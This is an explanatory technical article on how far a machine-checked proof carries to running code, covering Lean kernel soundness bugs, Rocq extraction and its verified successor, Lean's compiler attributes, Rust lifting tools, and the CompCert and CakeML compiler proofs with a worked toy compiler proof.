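# From a checked proof to running code: extraction, compilers, hardware and trust

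## The steps between a checked proof and a running program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. The proof first needs a specification, which is a precise statement in logic of what the program must do. It also needs a semantics for the programming language, which is a mathematical definition of what programs in that language do when they run. Without a semantics, the program has no mathematically defined behavior to prove theorems about.

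People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software that checks every step. The best known are Rocq (until recently Coq), Isabelle/HOL and Lean. Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, so a programmer can write a function and prove a theorem about it in the same file. A small component of Lean, the kernel, does the checking, and a checked proof is one that the kernel has accepted. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, explains that the kernel can be small because everything outside it, including the procedures that search for a proof, only supplies candidate proofs. A bug in the search therefore cannot make a false theorem pass. It also makes little difference whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof. As ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) points out, only the existence of a proof matters once the statement is right.

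The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in number theory, and the kernel accepted it because of a soundness bug, one that allows a proof of a false statement. The developers say they pushed a fix an hour after the report, in an account quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released the repair in version 4.32.2 on 28 July (Lean, 2026). The usual defence is to check proofs with a second, independently written kernel, since a false proof must then get past two programs with different bugs. However, a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written in Rust, also accepted Kumar's file because of an unrelated bug. The developers had fixed another soundness bug on 22 July (Lean, 2026), and work on *Lean4Lean* (2024), a checker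 written in Lean and partly proved correct, had exposed an earlier one.

Only a deliberately constructed file could trigger either July bug. The bugs therefore matter for proofs from untrusted sources, which the Lean developers say include unreviewed AI-generated proofs, but hardly at all for proofs written in good faith. Even if the kernel checked a proof correctly, many steps remain between the theorem and a running program.

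### One theorem

zlib is a C library that compresses data, and countless systems contain a copy of it. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes an experiment in which an AI agent converted zlib to Lean and proved that decompression undoes compression. In ordinary notation the theorem is:

> for every byte array *d* of fewer than 2³⁰ bytes, and every compression level *v*: decompress(compress(*d*, *v*)) = ok(*d*)

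The limit of 2³⁰ bytes is about 1 GB. The theorem covers every byte array below that size, and the number of such arrays has some 2.6 billion decimal digits, so no test suite could cover them all. De Moura calls the limit an artifact of the proof, because the AI agent needed a bound on "fuel", a cap on the number of steps, and picked one that was large enough. In a version of the theorem that Lean (2026) presented in June, the caller sets the maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any input up to that size.

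The statement is weak, since two functions that only copy their input would satisfy it. It also doesn't specify what decompress does with a file that compress did not produce, such as one from a stranger. Both are questions about the specification, and care in the later steps cannot repair a poor specification.

In the theorem, `compress` is a mathematical function from byte arrays to byte arrays. It takes no time, uses no memory and cannot crash. A computer instead runs the result of six steps, each of which replaces the previous object with a new one.

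| Link | Object before | Object that replaces it | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean compiler | Lean function | C source code | The C code computes the same results as the Lean definition |
| C compiler | C source code | Assembly code | The assembly code behaves only as the C code may |
| Assembler and linker | Assembly code | Executable file | The file encodes the right instructions and joins the right pieces |
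| Runtime and operating system | Executable file | Process in memory | Loading, memory allocation, input and output work as the program expects |
| Instruction set | Process in memory | Sequence of changes to registers and memory | The definition of each instruction is accurate |
| Chip | Sequence of changes to registers and memory | Physical events in a circuit | The circuit carries out the instruction set |

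### From the Lean source to the chip

The version of a Lean definition used in proofs differs from the version that gets compiled, even before any C code exists. According to Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean first translates a definition into its simpler core language. The compiler gets this definition with its recursion intact, while the kernel gets a version in which Lean has replaced the recursion with more primitive constructions, so that termination is certain. Lean also proves equations that relate the kernel's version to the definition as the programmer wrote it. These equations cover the difference between the two versions fairly well, but no such equations cover the C code.

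Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) documents a mismatch between the logical definition of a low-level Lean function and its compiled code. The function cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the definition yields the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. It was not in the kernel, and theorems about the logical definition stayed true, but they did not describe the code that the machine ran. The researchers got their spurious proof of Fermat's theorem with a Lean command that lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code. Lean lists that reliance as an extra axiom, so a reader who inspects the axioms can see it.

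Compiled code can also depend on proofs, even though the compiler deletes them because they compute nothing. In Lean, a programmer can read element *i* of an array without a run-time check by supplying a proof that *i* is within bounds, as ImperialViolet does in a small decompressor for the Zstandard format. jorendorff (2025) wrote a program that tried to read element 3000 of a three-element array, using `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of the proof that the index was within bounds. Lean gave a warning but still produced an executable, which crashed with a memory fault.

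The Lean compiler writes one C file per module, and an ordinary C compiler bundled with Lean turns each file into machine code. The C standard leaves the behavior of certain actions undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. A C compiler may translate a program that performs any of these actions in any way at all, so the generated C has to avoid them all. An ordinary linker then joins the machine code to Lean's runtime, which is written in C++, and to any other outside code the program uses. All this code shares memory with the functions in the theorem, so a stray write anywhere can corrupt them.

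The runtime and the operating system supply resources that the proof can ignore, such as memory. The logic allows a byte array of any length, but the runtime must correctly request, measure and release the memory for a real one. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, traces a buffer overflow to the array allocator in Lean's runtime, which the zlib theorem does not cover.

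A processor's instruction set, the set of instructions it can execute, is usually defined in a prose manual. To prove something about machine code, one first has to turn that manual into a formal model. Lean has at least two such models, LNSym for 64-bit ARM processors and Kraken for x64. In principle, one can use them to prove that a piece of assembly code equals a Lean function, which makes both compilers irrelevant for that piece. ImperialViolet tried this with LNSym, mostly using language models, and got it to work for tiny functions but could not make it scale.

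A proof can cover a chip's circuit design, which is a mathematical object, but not the physical chip made from it. seL4 is an operating-system core with one of the most thorough proofs in existence, and its team's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the proof assumes the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating conditions. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the model's predictions no longer hold.

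### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything unproved that must be right for the final claim to hold. A component is called "trusted" because the claim depends on it, whether or not it deserves trust.

The size of a theorem's TCB depends heavily on what a person wants from the theorem. A mathematician who only wants to know that it is true relies on Lean's logic and the source code of whichever checkers he uses; de Moura puts a kernel at a few thousand lines. Someone who runs the compiled program also relies on the Lean compiler, the C++ runtime, the code generator (LLVM by default) and all outside code that the linker brings in, according to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Trust*, a chapter of the same guide to Lean's kernel, reproduces a longer list by Mario Carneiro that includes the firmware, the operating system and the hardware, down to magnets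 on the hard drive. By these lists, all six links are in the TCB when a programmer compiles the zlib functions in the usual way.

### Four ways to treat a link

An engineer can do four things about a link.

A proof that a compiler is correct covers every program it compiles. CompCert, a C compiler, is the standard example. This approach requires formal semantics for both the source and target languages, plus a large proof about a program that keeps changing. In a December 2025 thread on Lean Zulip (2025), Lean's discussion forum, one participant thought a verified Lean compiler was realistic in the long term but not yet on the agenda.

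**Checking each output.** The translator can have bugs, provided that a separate tool proves each result faithful to its source. The seL4 team does this with an ordinary C compiler, and concludes that the compiler and linker no longer need to be trusted on supported processors with the right compiler settings. The checking tools take their place in the TCB. The team acknowledges that two of the automatic ones, Z3 and SONOLAR, give less assurance than the proof assistants.

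Engineers test a translator by running it on many programs and comparing the results with what the semantics allows. Testing can find bugs but cannot rule them out. Its advantage over proof is that a test can run on a real chip.

A proof can assume that some of the code is correct. The seL4 proof does this for about 340 lines of ARM assembly and about 1,200 lines of boot code, which people have reviewed by hand. Such an assumption is still useful when it is explicit and short, because a sceptic then knows which few pieces to read out of many thousands of lines.

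Engineers can also replace one assumption with another they prefer. SampCert, a library proved in Lean, generates the random noise for privacy-preserving statistics, and Amazon uses it in production. Its developers wrote their own translator out of Lean, so their TCB includes that translator but not the Lean compiler, according to Lean. This replacement doesn't prove either program correct, so it is an improvement only if the translator is easier to get right than the compiler.

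### Why the whole claim needs every link

Call the seven objects in the chain P₀ (the Lean function) to P₆ (the events in the chip), and write B(P) for the set of things that P can do. The theorem establishes that everything in B(P₀) satisfies the specification. A link is sound if the lower object can do only what the higher one allows, a relation that computer scientists call refinement:

> B(P₆) ⊆ B(P₅) ⊆ B(P₄) ⊆ B(P₃) ⊆ B(P₂) ⊆ B(P₁) ⊆ B(P₀)

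If all six inclusions hold, then B(P₆) lies inside B(P₀), and whatever the chip does satisfies the specification. The end-to-end claim therefore depends on the theorem and all six inclusions. If any one of these is missing, the argument fails. The program may well still work, but the theorem is no longer a reason to think so.

Two complications cause trouble in practice. First, neighbouring links have to agree on the semantics of the language between them. If one team proves the Lean compiler correct against one semantics of C, and another team proves a C compiler correct against a slightly different one, both theorems can be true without combining into one proof covering both steps. Second, a real program can run out of memory, which the mathematical function never does, so the inclusions as written are strictly false. The weaker claim that any answer the program returns is right still holds.

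Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six links has a 1% probability of being wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is then at most 6 × 1% = 6%, however the faults depend on one another. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. The total risk is tolerable at these figures, and proving any one link correct would lower the bound to 5%.

A failure rate like 1% is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, because it would most likely reflect experience with ordinary inputs. Lean's string function almost never failed on those, since hardly any program asks for a byte at an astronomically large position. But an attacker who can choose the position gets the wrong answer every time. How often failures occur doesn't matter to him, only whether he can supply an input that causes one. He can also spend a year studying one of the links, or tamper with a compiler before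 its users install it.

The attacker also needs to break only one link, and will pick the easiest. Suppose engineers prove five of the six links perfectly and leave the sixth alone. The bound in the invented calculation falls from 6% to 1%, but if the sixth link was already the easiest to attack, the attacker's task is no harder than before.

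## Proofs about code extraction

A function written in a proof assistant has to be translated into ordinary code before a conventional compiler can handle it. Rocq does this by extraction, which translates the function into a high-level language, by default OCaml, that an existing compiler can then compile. *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq's extraction pipeline* (Dima, 2025) traces the method to Christine Paulin-Mohring's work of 1989 and the present implementation to Pierre Letouzey's thesis of 2004. Most of CompCert, the verified C compiler, is written in Rocq and extracted to OCaml.

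Rocq's standard extractor has no correctness proof. An alternative with a proof has existed since 2024, but its theorem applies only under conditions that many real programs don't meet.

### How extraction works

In Rocq, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. A function can therefore take a proof as an argument or return one. Most verified programs mix proofs with ordinary data, so extraction has to separate the two.

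Extraction begins with erasure, which replaces every type and every proof with a placeholder, written □ and pronounced "box". Rocq's typing rules ensure that no computed value depends on the content of a proof, so erasure does not change the program's result. Some programs do inspect proofs, though. In *MetaRocq*, Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues (2025) give the example of a function that reverses a list whose length is part of its type. The function converts the list from one type to another by inspecting a proof that two ways of writing the length are equal. A proof of equality can have only one form, so the inspection has only one possible outcome, and erasure replaces the inspection with that outcome.

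The result is a program in λ□ ("lambda-box"), a small untyped language with functions, data constructors, case analysis, recursion and the box. Some boxes have to stay because OCaml evaluates an expression as soon as it reaches it, so code that takes a proof as its argument would run too early if the extractor deleted the argument. The standard extractor then works out OCaml types for the program, renames identifiers that clash with OCaml's reserved words, and prints the result as OCaml source.

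Take the Rocq type { *n* : nat | *n* < 10 }. Its values are pairs of a natural number and a proof that the number is below 10. Rocq builds such a pair with a constructor named `exist`, whose four arguments are the type of the number, the property, the number and the proof. If *p* is a proof that 3 < 10, the pair shrinks as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original Rocq term | exist(nat, "below 10", 3, *p*) |
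| Erase types and proofs | exist(□, □, 3, □) |
| Drop the type parameters | exist(3, □) |
| Unwrap a constructor that holds only one real value | 3 |

The standard extractor goes all the way to the bare 3, which has the same OCaml type as any other natural number. The newer, verified extractor keeps the pair with its box by default, as the tutorial MetaRocq's *Library Malfunction.Examples.simple.tutorial* demonstrates on a similar type, and has an option that goes further. (MetaRocq is a project that formalizes Rocq inside Rocq.)

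With either extractor, the running program contains no check that the number is below 10. If hand-written OCaml code passes 11 to an extracted function that expects a number below 10, OCaml accepts it. Every theorem about that function assumes the bound, so none applies to the call.

### Casts where OCaml's types are too weak

Rocq's types can depend on values in ways that OCaml's cannot. *Verified Extraction and Type-Checking for Coq in Coq* (Arends, 2025) gives the example of a function on natural numbers that returns the Boolean false when its input is zero and the preceding number otherwise. This is well typed in Rocq because the return type is a function of the input. OCaml has no such type, so the extractor wraps both results in `Obj.magic`, an OCaml function that returns its argument unchanged but lets the type checker treat it as having any type.

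OCaml's type checker normally rules out memory corruption, and each `Obj.magic` turns off that check at one spot. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, found that CompCert contains such casts only where the extractor put them. In theory, a bug in the extractor could produce OCaml code that corrupts memory or computes the wrong result. They consider this unlikely, since extraction is a generic, largely syntactic process, and a bug in it would have to yield code that compiles, passes tests and is only occasionally wrong. The extractor bugs they knew of made OCaml reject the program, and they knew of none that could make CompCert miscompile a program. But CompCert is perhaps the only major project that uses the extractor, so the extractor has had little testing.

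The MetaRocq team ran into the harmless kind of failure with a type checker for Rocq that they had written in Rocq. According to *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), their first attempt to extract it failed because OCaml could not type the generated code, and they had to change their Rocq definitions to fix this. They describe verifying the erasure procedure as the obvious next step.

### A theorem that the running program contradicts

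Even if the extractor works perfectly, a Rocq program that calls OCaml code can violate a theorem proved about it. To make such a call, the programmer declares an axiom, which is a name with a type but no definition, and tells the extractor to replace it with a given piece of OCaml.

Monniaux and Boulmé construct a very short example. They declare an axiom *f*, a function that takes no real input (its argument type has a single value, written `tt`) and returns a natural number. They bind *f* to an OCaml function with a hidden counter, which adds one to the counter at every call and returns the new value. Then they define a Boolean:

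> *z* = (*f*(tt) equals *f*(tt))

Rocq proves that *z* is true in a couple of lines, because both sides are the same expression. In the extracted program, one call returns 1 and the other returns 2, so *z* is false.

A Rocq function always returns the same output for the same input, but the OCaml function does not. This mismatch doesn't come from a bug in the kernel, the extractor or OCaml. The axiom isn't false in any ordinary sense either, since it only asserts that some function of this type exists, and many do.

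A compiler writer could make the same mistake for a good reason. Comparing two large data structures can be slow, but OCaml can compare their memory addresses instead, which takes almost no time. Suppose a programmer declares this address comparison as an ordinary Rocq function, and *x* and *y* are two separate copies of the number 1. Rocq treats *x* and *y* as the same thing, so the programmer can prove that comparing *x* with *x* gives the same answer as comparing *x* with *y*. At run time, the first comparison returns true and the second returns false.

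Axioms for foreign code can fail in two other ways. First, an axiom can be contradictory. A programmer who mistypes *n* < 10 as *n* < 0 has declared a natural number below zero, and anything can be proved in Rocq from that contradiction. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that proving the declared type has a value rules out this error. Second, even with such a proof, the OCaml code can violate the axiom. Extraction erases the condition *n* < 10, so a programmer can bind the constant to 11, and the extracted code may then reach branches that were proved unreachable in Rocq.

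Someone auditing a verified program can have Rocq list the axioms behind a theorem, but that list does not include the OCaml code bound to them. The auditor has to read each binding and decide whether the code meets its declared type and whether it behaves like a mathematical function. This is manageable if the bindings are few and short, and much easier if the proofs assume as little as possible about the foreign code. CompCert takes this approach when it calls OCaml for jobs such as register allocation, which assigns a program's variables to the processor's registers. The OCaml code serves as an oracle, returning a candidate answer that verified code may check. The proofs use no axiom that the answer is right.

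Even so, some of the hidden-state problem remains. CompCert's register allocator has a few global variables that change between calls, so two calls on the same input might produce different allocations. Monniaux and Boulmé think it unlikely that CompCert would call the allocator twice and go wrong because the results differ, but they admit that this is not obviously impossible. A stricter method gives foreign functions a type under which two calls may return different values, so Rocq can no longer prove the results equal. Boulmé and Vandendorpe (2019), in *Embedding Untrusted Imperative ML Oracles into Coq Verified Code*, develop a way to verify Rocq code that calls untrusted OCaml functions like these. But every function that calls them, directly or indirectly, must also use the special type, which for CompCert would mean rewriting a significant part of the compiler.

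### What the verified extractor proves

In *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml*, Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau (2024) wrote a new extractor in Rocq, on top of MetaRocq, and proved it correct there. OCaml has no formal semantics on which to base a theorem about its source code, so they chose Malfunction as the target and defined its semantics in Rocq. Malfunction is a small untyped language very close to the one the OCaml compiler uses internally. Because it has no types, the new extractor needs no `Obj.magic`.

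The main theorem concerns a Rocq term *t* that is closed (it has no free variables), uses no axioms, and has a first-order data type, which means a type such as Booleans or numbers whose values contain no functions. If *t* reduces to *v*, and *v* cannot reduce any further, then for every heap *h*:

> starting from heap *h*, compile(*t*) evaluates to value(*v*) and leaves the heap equal to *h*

The heap is the memory that holds changeable data, and value(*v*) is the Malfunction form of *v*. So the compiled program terminates with the right answer and has no side effects. Only the result must have a first-order type. According to the developers' announcement, *Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19*, the definitions that compute it may use any of Rocq's types, including those that OCaml cannot express.

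The formal statement in Arends also requires that no data type in the program's environment takes parameters. Rocq's generic list type takes one, the type of its elements. Yet the announcement includes lists of natural numbers among the types covered, so the developers may have removed the condition after the paper.

Tabareau and colleagues set out the reasoning for a term *t* that has the type of natural numbers:

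1. Reduction of *t* stops at some irreducible term *n*.
2. Reduction preserves types, and an irreducible closed term of this type is a numeral, so *n* is an actual number.
3. Evaluating *t* in the order that OCaml uses, with arguments before calls, also reaches *n*.
4. The erased program evaluates to the erased form of *n*, which is the same number.

Step 1 assumes as an axiom that the reduction of a well-typed term always terminates. The MetaRocq team cannot prove this in Rocq, because the proof would imply that Rocq is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving Rocq's consistency in Rocq itself. The theorem about extraction therefore depends on Rocq's logic being sound, as does every other theorem proved in Rocq.

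Few useful programs compute one fixed value, so Forster and colleagues also prove that OCaml code can safely call an extracted function whose inputs and output are first-order data. A decompressor that maps one list of numbers to another would qualify. To prove this, they had to show that functions compiled from Rocq never touch the heap.

They show that no such guarantee is possible for functions that take other functions as arguments. Arends reproduces their counterexample, `assumes_pure`, which takes a function *f* that returns a Boolean and calls it twice. If one call returns true, `assumes_pure` prepares a function; if it returns false, it prepares the number 0. If the other call returns true, `assumes_pure` treats what it prepared as a function and calls it. In Rocq both calls to *f* give the same answer, so the program is safe. An OCaml programmer can supply an *f* with hidden state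 that returns false first and true afterwards. The program then tries to call 0 as a function and crashes with a memory fault. The OCaml type checker accepts the program because `assumes_pure` has an ordinary OCaml type.

The cause is the same as in the counter example, but this time no axiom is involved. A theorem about a higher-order function covers only arguments that behave like Rocq functions, and OCaml programmers can't see that condition in the function's type.

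### What stays trusted, and the tool in 2026

Proving the extractor correct removes erasure and the translation to Malfunction from the trusted computing base. According to the tool's documentation, MetaRocq's *Verified Extraction from Rocq to OCaml* (2022), the Malfunction and OCaml compilers turn the extractor's output into object code. Neither compiler has been proved correct, so both remain trusted. The runtime, including its garbage collector, must also be trusted, as must any OCaml or C code that the programmer links in. This includes the code for any axioms, which the tool accepts and turns into external calls even though the correctness theorem excludes them.

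Malfunction code has no types, so the OCaml compiler reads the types of the extracted functions from a separate interface file. An unverified generator writes this file, and a mistake there would let the compiler accept a call that misinterprets the data. The tutorial advises programmers to export only first-order types.

The proof also leaves out some features of the extractor. The documentation lists the translation of infinite data structures, the inlining of functions, and the unwrapping step that turns exist(3, □) into 3. MetaRocq 1.5 added an unverified step that can replace Rocq's natural numbers with a fast arithmetic library. Programmers have a strong reason to want this, because Rocq stores the number *n* as a chain of *n* constructors. They can instead use Rocq's binary number types, which the theorem covers, but Dima notes that converting between these and the natural numbers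 is a frequent nuisance.

The tool is itself a Rocq program, so it also needed extracting. Its developers extracted it with the old extractor, then used the resulting program to extract it again. Users run the program produced by the second extraction.

Rocq (2026) lists version 1.0.0 of the verified extractor, for Rocq 9.1, as published on 13 March 2026. The developers had called version 0.9.2, from July 2024, complete enough for real projects but not quite polished. The listing for 1.0.0 shows no other package that depends on it, so the theorem does not yet seem to cover much published software. The speed of the extracted code is unlikely to be the obstacle. In the benchmarks that Arends reproduces, code from the verified extractor took about 10% less time than optimized code from the old extractor on a hash function, and about 35% more on the slowest other test that both could run.

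### CertiCoq and the route from Isabelle to CakeML

CertiCoq compiles Rocq programs to C and thereby avoids the OCaml compiler. The project began in 2015 with an unverified erasure step, which MetaRocq's verified erasure can now replace. CertiCoq's output is in Clight, a simplified form of C that CompCert also uses internally. A user can therefore pass the output to CompCert and get assembly code, and the two proofs meet at a language that both projects define in the same way. A user who chooses an ordinary C compiler instead has to trust that compiler. In the benchmarks just mentioned, CertiCoq's programs took about a third longer than those of the verified extractor. (The comparison used GCC, an unverified C compiler, to compile CertiCoq's output.)

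Isabelle's ordinary code generator prints programs in ML-family and other languages without a correctness proof. In 2018 Lars Hupel and Tobias Nipkow published a tool that translates Isabelle definitions into CakeML, a dialect of ML, with proofs. For each program, the tool first translates the definitions into a formal representation of code and has Isabelle prove that this code computes the same results. If a bug in the translator produces wrong code, the proof fails and the user gets an error message instead of a program. The later stages are fixed translations that Hupel and Nipkow proved correct once for all programs. CakeML's compiler, which has its own correctness proof, then translates the program to machine code.

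*Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (Annenkov, Milo and colleagues, 2021) also combines the two kinds of proof, in an extractor for Rust, the web language Elm and two blockchain languages. For each program, the extractor's preparatory steps generate a proof that the rewritten term equals the original, while MetaRocq's general theorem covers erasure. The final step, printing the program in the target language, has no proof.

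Pit-Claudel (2021), in *Relational compilation for end-to-end verification*, extends proof production by treating compilation as a search for a proof that some low-level program matches a given mathematical function. When the search succeeds, it yields both the program and the proof. Traditionally, extraction was automatic but produced unverified programs of average speed, while writing a C program by hand and proving it equal to the function produced fast, verified code but required manual work.

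### How Lean's compiler treats definitions

Lean has no counterpart to these theorems. Its compiler has been written in Lean since version 4.22, so in principle one could prove things about it in Lean, but for now it remains in the trusted computing base.

The compiler also does more than an extractor, which leaves more room for error. According to Dima, it removes proofs, rewrites the program as a sequence of basic operations, applies a series of optimizations, inserts instructions for reference counting, and finally prints C code. Reference counting manages memory by tracking how many references to each object exist. If the last reference to an object is about to disappear, the compiled code can reuse the object's memory for a new one. This makes Lean programs fast, but a mistake in the counting could make the program overwrite data it still needs.

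A Lean programmer can also tell the compiler to ignore a function's definition and use something else. Lean has three attributes for this:

| Attribute | What runs instead of the definition | Does Lean require a proof that the two agree? |
|---|---|---|
| `csimp` | Another Lean function | Yes |
| `implemented_by` | Another Lean function, which may be unsafe | No |
| `extern` | A C function | No |

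Lean's documentation for `implemented_by` states that Lean does not check the replacement against the original. It warns that a wrong replacement makes it possible to prove a false statement through `native_decide`, the command that lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code. Its example is a function that compares two arrays' memory addresses before their contents. This replacement is harmless because two arrays at the same address are equal, and if the addresses differ, the program compares the contents as usual. But the programmer has to make that argument informally, and Lean would also accept a replacement for which the argument fails.

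These replacements are very common in Lean. Its logic builds natural numbers one constructor at a time, as Rocq's does, and defines an array as a list, but the running program uses machine integers, a C library for large numbers, and real arrays. Even a Lean program that only adds two numbers therefore depends on C code that no theorem covers. The string bug that Trail of Bits found was a mismatch of this general kind. A C function must also follow Lean's memory rules. According to Lean's reference manual, by default the function must pass on or release each object it receives exactly once.

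Dima tested whether Lean could use Rocq's pipeline instead. He wrote an erasure step from Lean to λ□, then compiled the result using Malfunction and the OCaml compiler. On a small set of benchmarks, the programs ran about 2.5 times slower than with Lean's own compiler, though the slowdown varied widely. Much of the difference came from arrays, which Lean can often update in place because it tracks reference counts. His erasure step has no proof, and it does not support input and output or fixed-width integers. The experiment still makes verified extraction from Lean look feasible for programs that can tolerate the slowdown, because λ□ fits Lean's core language closely.

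### Lifting existing Rust into a prover

Extraction starts from a program in the proof assistant, but most software starts as ordinary source code, which has to be translated into the proof assistant. There are two well-known ways to do this for Rust, a systems language with strict rules about memory. In the first, Charon reads an intermediate form of the program produced by rustc, the standard Rust compiler, and Aeneas translates Charon's output into functions for Lean, Rocq and other provers. The second is hax, which translates a subset of Rust for several provers.

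Rust's rules make the translation practical. Suppose a Rust function receives a reference to a 32-bit number and adds one to the number. In C, other parts of the program might hold the same address, so a proof would have to keep track of memory. Rust guarantees that no other part of the program can use the number while the function may change it. Aeneas can therefore turn the function into a mathematical one that takes *x* and returns either *x* + 1 or an error if the result does not fit in 32 bits. Rust's test builds stop on overflow, while its release builds wrap around to zero by default. A proof that the error never occurs also shows that this difference does not affect the function.

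The program that runs is the original Rust program, so engineers keep their code, its speed and their usual tools. Some projects with AI-written proofs have chosen this route. It requires trust in the lifting tool and rustc. If the lifting tool mistranslates a function, the proof is about a different program. Proving that this never happens would require a formal semantics of Rust, and the language has no official one. Rustc's translation from its intermediate form to machine code is also unproven. Charon takes its input from rustc, so an error that rustc makes before that point affects the proof and the executable in the same way and does less damage than a later one. Both tools also need hand-written models of library functions that they can't translate. Such a model has the same status as a Rocq axiom bound to OCaml code, and somebody has to check that the real function matches it.

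### Whether a mature compiler is safer than a young verified one

Monniaux and Boulmé are not convinced that a verified code generator is preferable to an unverified compiler. They concede that printing OCaml and running the OCaml compiler adds a lot to the trusted computing base. However, a generator that produces machine code directly needs accurate descriptions of the processor's instructions, the conventions for passing arguments between functions, and the interface to foreign code. These descriptions are hard to get right, and a proof assumes they are correct. Developers find errors in them through extensive testing. Everyone who uses OCaml helps test its code generator, whereas a generator built for a few proof-assistant projects gets very little testing.

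Supporters of verified generators can answer that heavy use is a weaker test than it looks, because it exercises the programs people normally write, while extracted code contains leftover boxes, casts and data structures that few OCaml programmers would choose. Dima notes that widely used compilers still miscompile programs despite regular testing. The developers of a verified generator could also test it heavily, concentrating on the instruction descriptions and interfaces, since the proof already covers the translation between them.

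Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different parts of the generator. Testing works best for components with many users and errors that soon show, such as the argument-passing conventions, where a mistake would break most programs at once. Proof is most valuable for parts like erasure, where errors could stay hidden and there are few users to find them, since few major projects use Rocq's extractor. The tool of Forster and colleagues follows this division, with a proof for erasure and the widely used OCaml compiler for the rest. This is a sensible compromise for most programs, but it is less reassuring for one that processes files from strangers, since an attacker can look for inputs that ordinary use never produced.

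## Proofs about the compilers CompCert and CakeML

Extraction produces a program in an ordinary language, which a compiler must then turn into machine code. A buggy compiler can silently produce wrong code from a correct program. CompCert, a compiler for C, and CakeML, a compiler for the ML dialect of the same name, have checked proofs that cover most of this step. CompCert's proof is in Rocq, and CakeML's is in HOL4, a proof assistant closely related to Isabelle/HOL.

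### Semantic preservation

Let S be a source program and C the compiler's output, with B(P) again standing for everything that P can do. Semantic preservation is the theorem that, for every S and C:

> if compile(S) = ok(C) and S has no undefined behavior, then B(C) ⊆ B(S)

CompCert's manual defines a program's behavior as the sequence of input and output operations it performs, and whether and how it terminates. Accesses to variables marked `volatile`, which hardware may read or change, count as input and output. The definition excludes running time and memory use. A cryptographic routine written to take the same time for every key might therefore take different times for different keys after compilation, and the theorem would still be true.

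The relation is an inclusion because C often permits several outcomes. The C standard doesn't specify which function runs first in the expression f() + g(). If f prints A and g prints B, the source program has two possible behaviors, AB and BA, and the compiled program needs to have only one of them.

The theorem covers only successful compilations, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, but this is harmless because users would notice at once. The condition on undefined behavior is more serious because C programmers can violate it unknowingly. If a program reads past the end of an array, the formula puts no limit on what the compiled code does. CompCert's theorem is slightly stronger and requires the compiled program to do everything that the source program does before the error. Someone therefore has to prove separately that the program never makes such an error, usually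 with a tool that analyses C source code. After that, any property proved for all of B(S) also holds for the compiled program.

### A toy compiler and its proof

The oldest compiler proof dates from 1967, according to CompCert's manual, and covers the translation of arithmetic expressions into instructions for a stack machine. The proof is short, and a small version needs only numbers, variables and subtraction.

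The machine keeps a stack of numbers and has three instructions. "push *n*" puts the number *n* on top of the stack, and "load *x*" does the same with the current value of the variable *x*. "sub" removes the top number *q* and the number *p* below it, and puts *p* − *q* in their place. The table defines the value of each expression and the code that the compiler produces for it.

| Expression *e* | val(*e*) | comp(*e*) |
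|---|---|---|
| a number *n* | *n* | push *n* |
| a variable *x* | the current value of *x* | load *x* |
| *a* − *b* | val(*a*) − val(*b*) | comp(*a*), then comp(*b*), then sub |

For 7 − (*x* − 2), the compiler produces push 7, load *x*, push 2, sub, sub. If *x* is 5, the stack goes from empty to 7, then 7 5, then 7 5 2, then 7 3, and finally 4, which is the right answer.

To prove that this always works, write run(*c*, *s*) for the stack that results from running code *c* on stack *s*, and *s* · *v* for the stack *s* with *v* added on top. The theorem is that, for every expression *e* and every stack *s*:

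> run(comp(*e*), *s*) = *s* · val(*e*)

The theorem has to hold for every stack, not just the empty one, because the code for *b* runs when the value of *a* is already on the stack. The proof is by induction on the structure of the expression. One proves the theorem for numbers and variables, and then for *a* − *b*, assuming it holds for *a* and for *b*. Since every expression is built from finitely many such parts, the theorem holds for all expressions.

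Numbers and variables follow directly from the definitions of push and load. For subtraction, the stack changes like this:

| Code that has run | Stack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none | *s* | starting point |
| comp(*a*) | *s* · val(*a*) | assumption for *a* |
| comp(*b*) | *s* · val(*a*) · val(*b*) | assumption for *b*, applied to the stack *s* · val(*a*) |
| sub | *s* · (val(*a*) − val(*b*)) | definition of sub |

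The last stack is *s* · val(*a* − *b*), which completes the proof.

If the compiler put the code for *b* before the code for *a*, the table would end with val(*b*) − val(*a*), and the proof would fail. But a compiler proof also relies on an accurate model of the target machine. If the real machine's sub instruction subtracted the other way round, the proof for the compiler as defined would still go through, but the machine would get almost every subtraction wrong.

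### Simulation proofs

The toy language has no loops and no output, so its proof can compare final values. For a real language, the proof has to compare whole executions, some of which never end. The standard method is simulation. One defines a relation *s* ~ *t* between states of the source program and states of the compiled program, which holds when *t* represents *s*. For example, *t* might hold the same values as *s*, but in registers instead of named variables. Then one proves two facts:

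- The initial states are related.
- If *s* ~ *t* and the source program steps from *s* to *s*′, the compiled program can go from *t* to some *t*′ in one or more steps, with the same input and output, so that *s*′ ~ *t*′.

Applying the rule for steps over and over matches an execution of any length, including an infinite one.

Optimizations complicate this, because a compiler may delete an instruction and leave nothing to match it. If the proof allowed the compiled program to take no step without limit, a source program that loops forever could match a compiled program that has stopped. Proofs usually prevent this by defining a quantity that shrinks whenever the compiled program takes no step, so that this can happen only finitely many times in a row.

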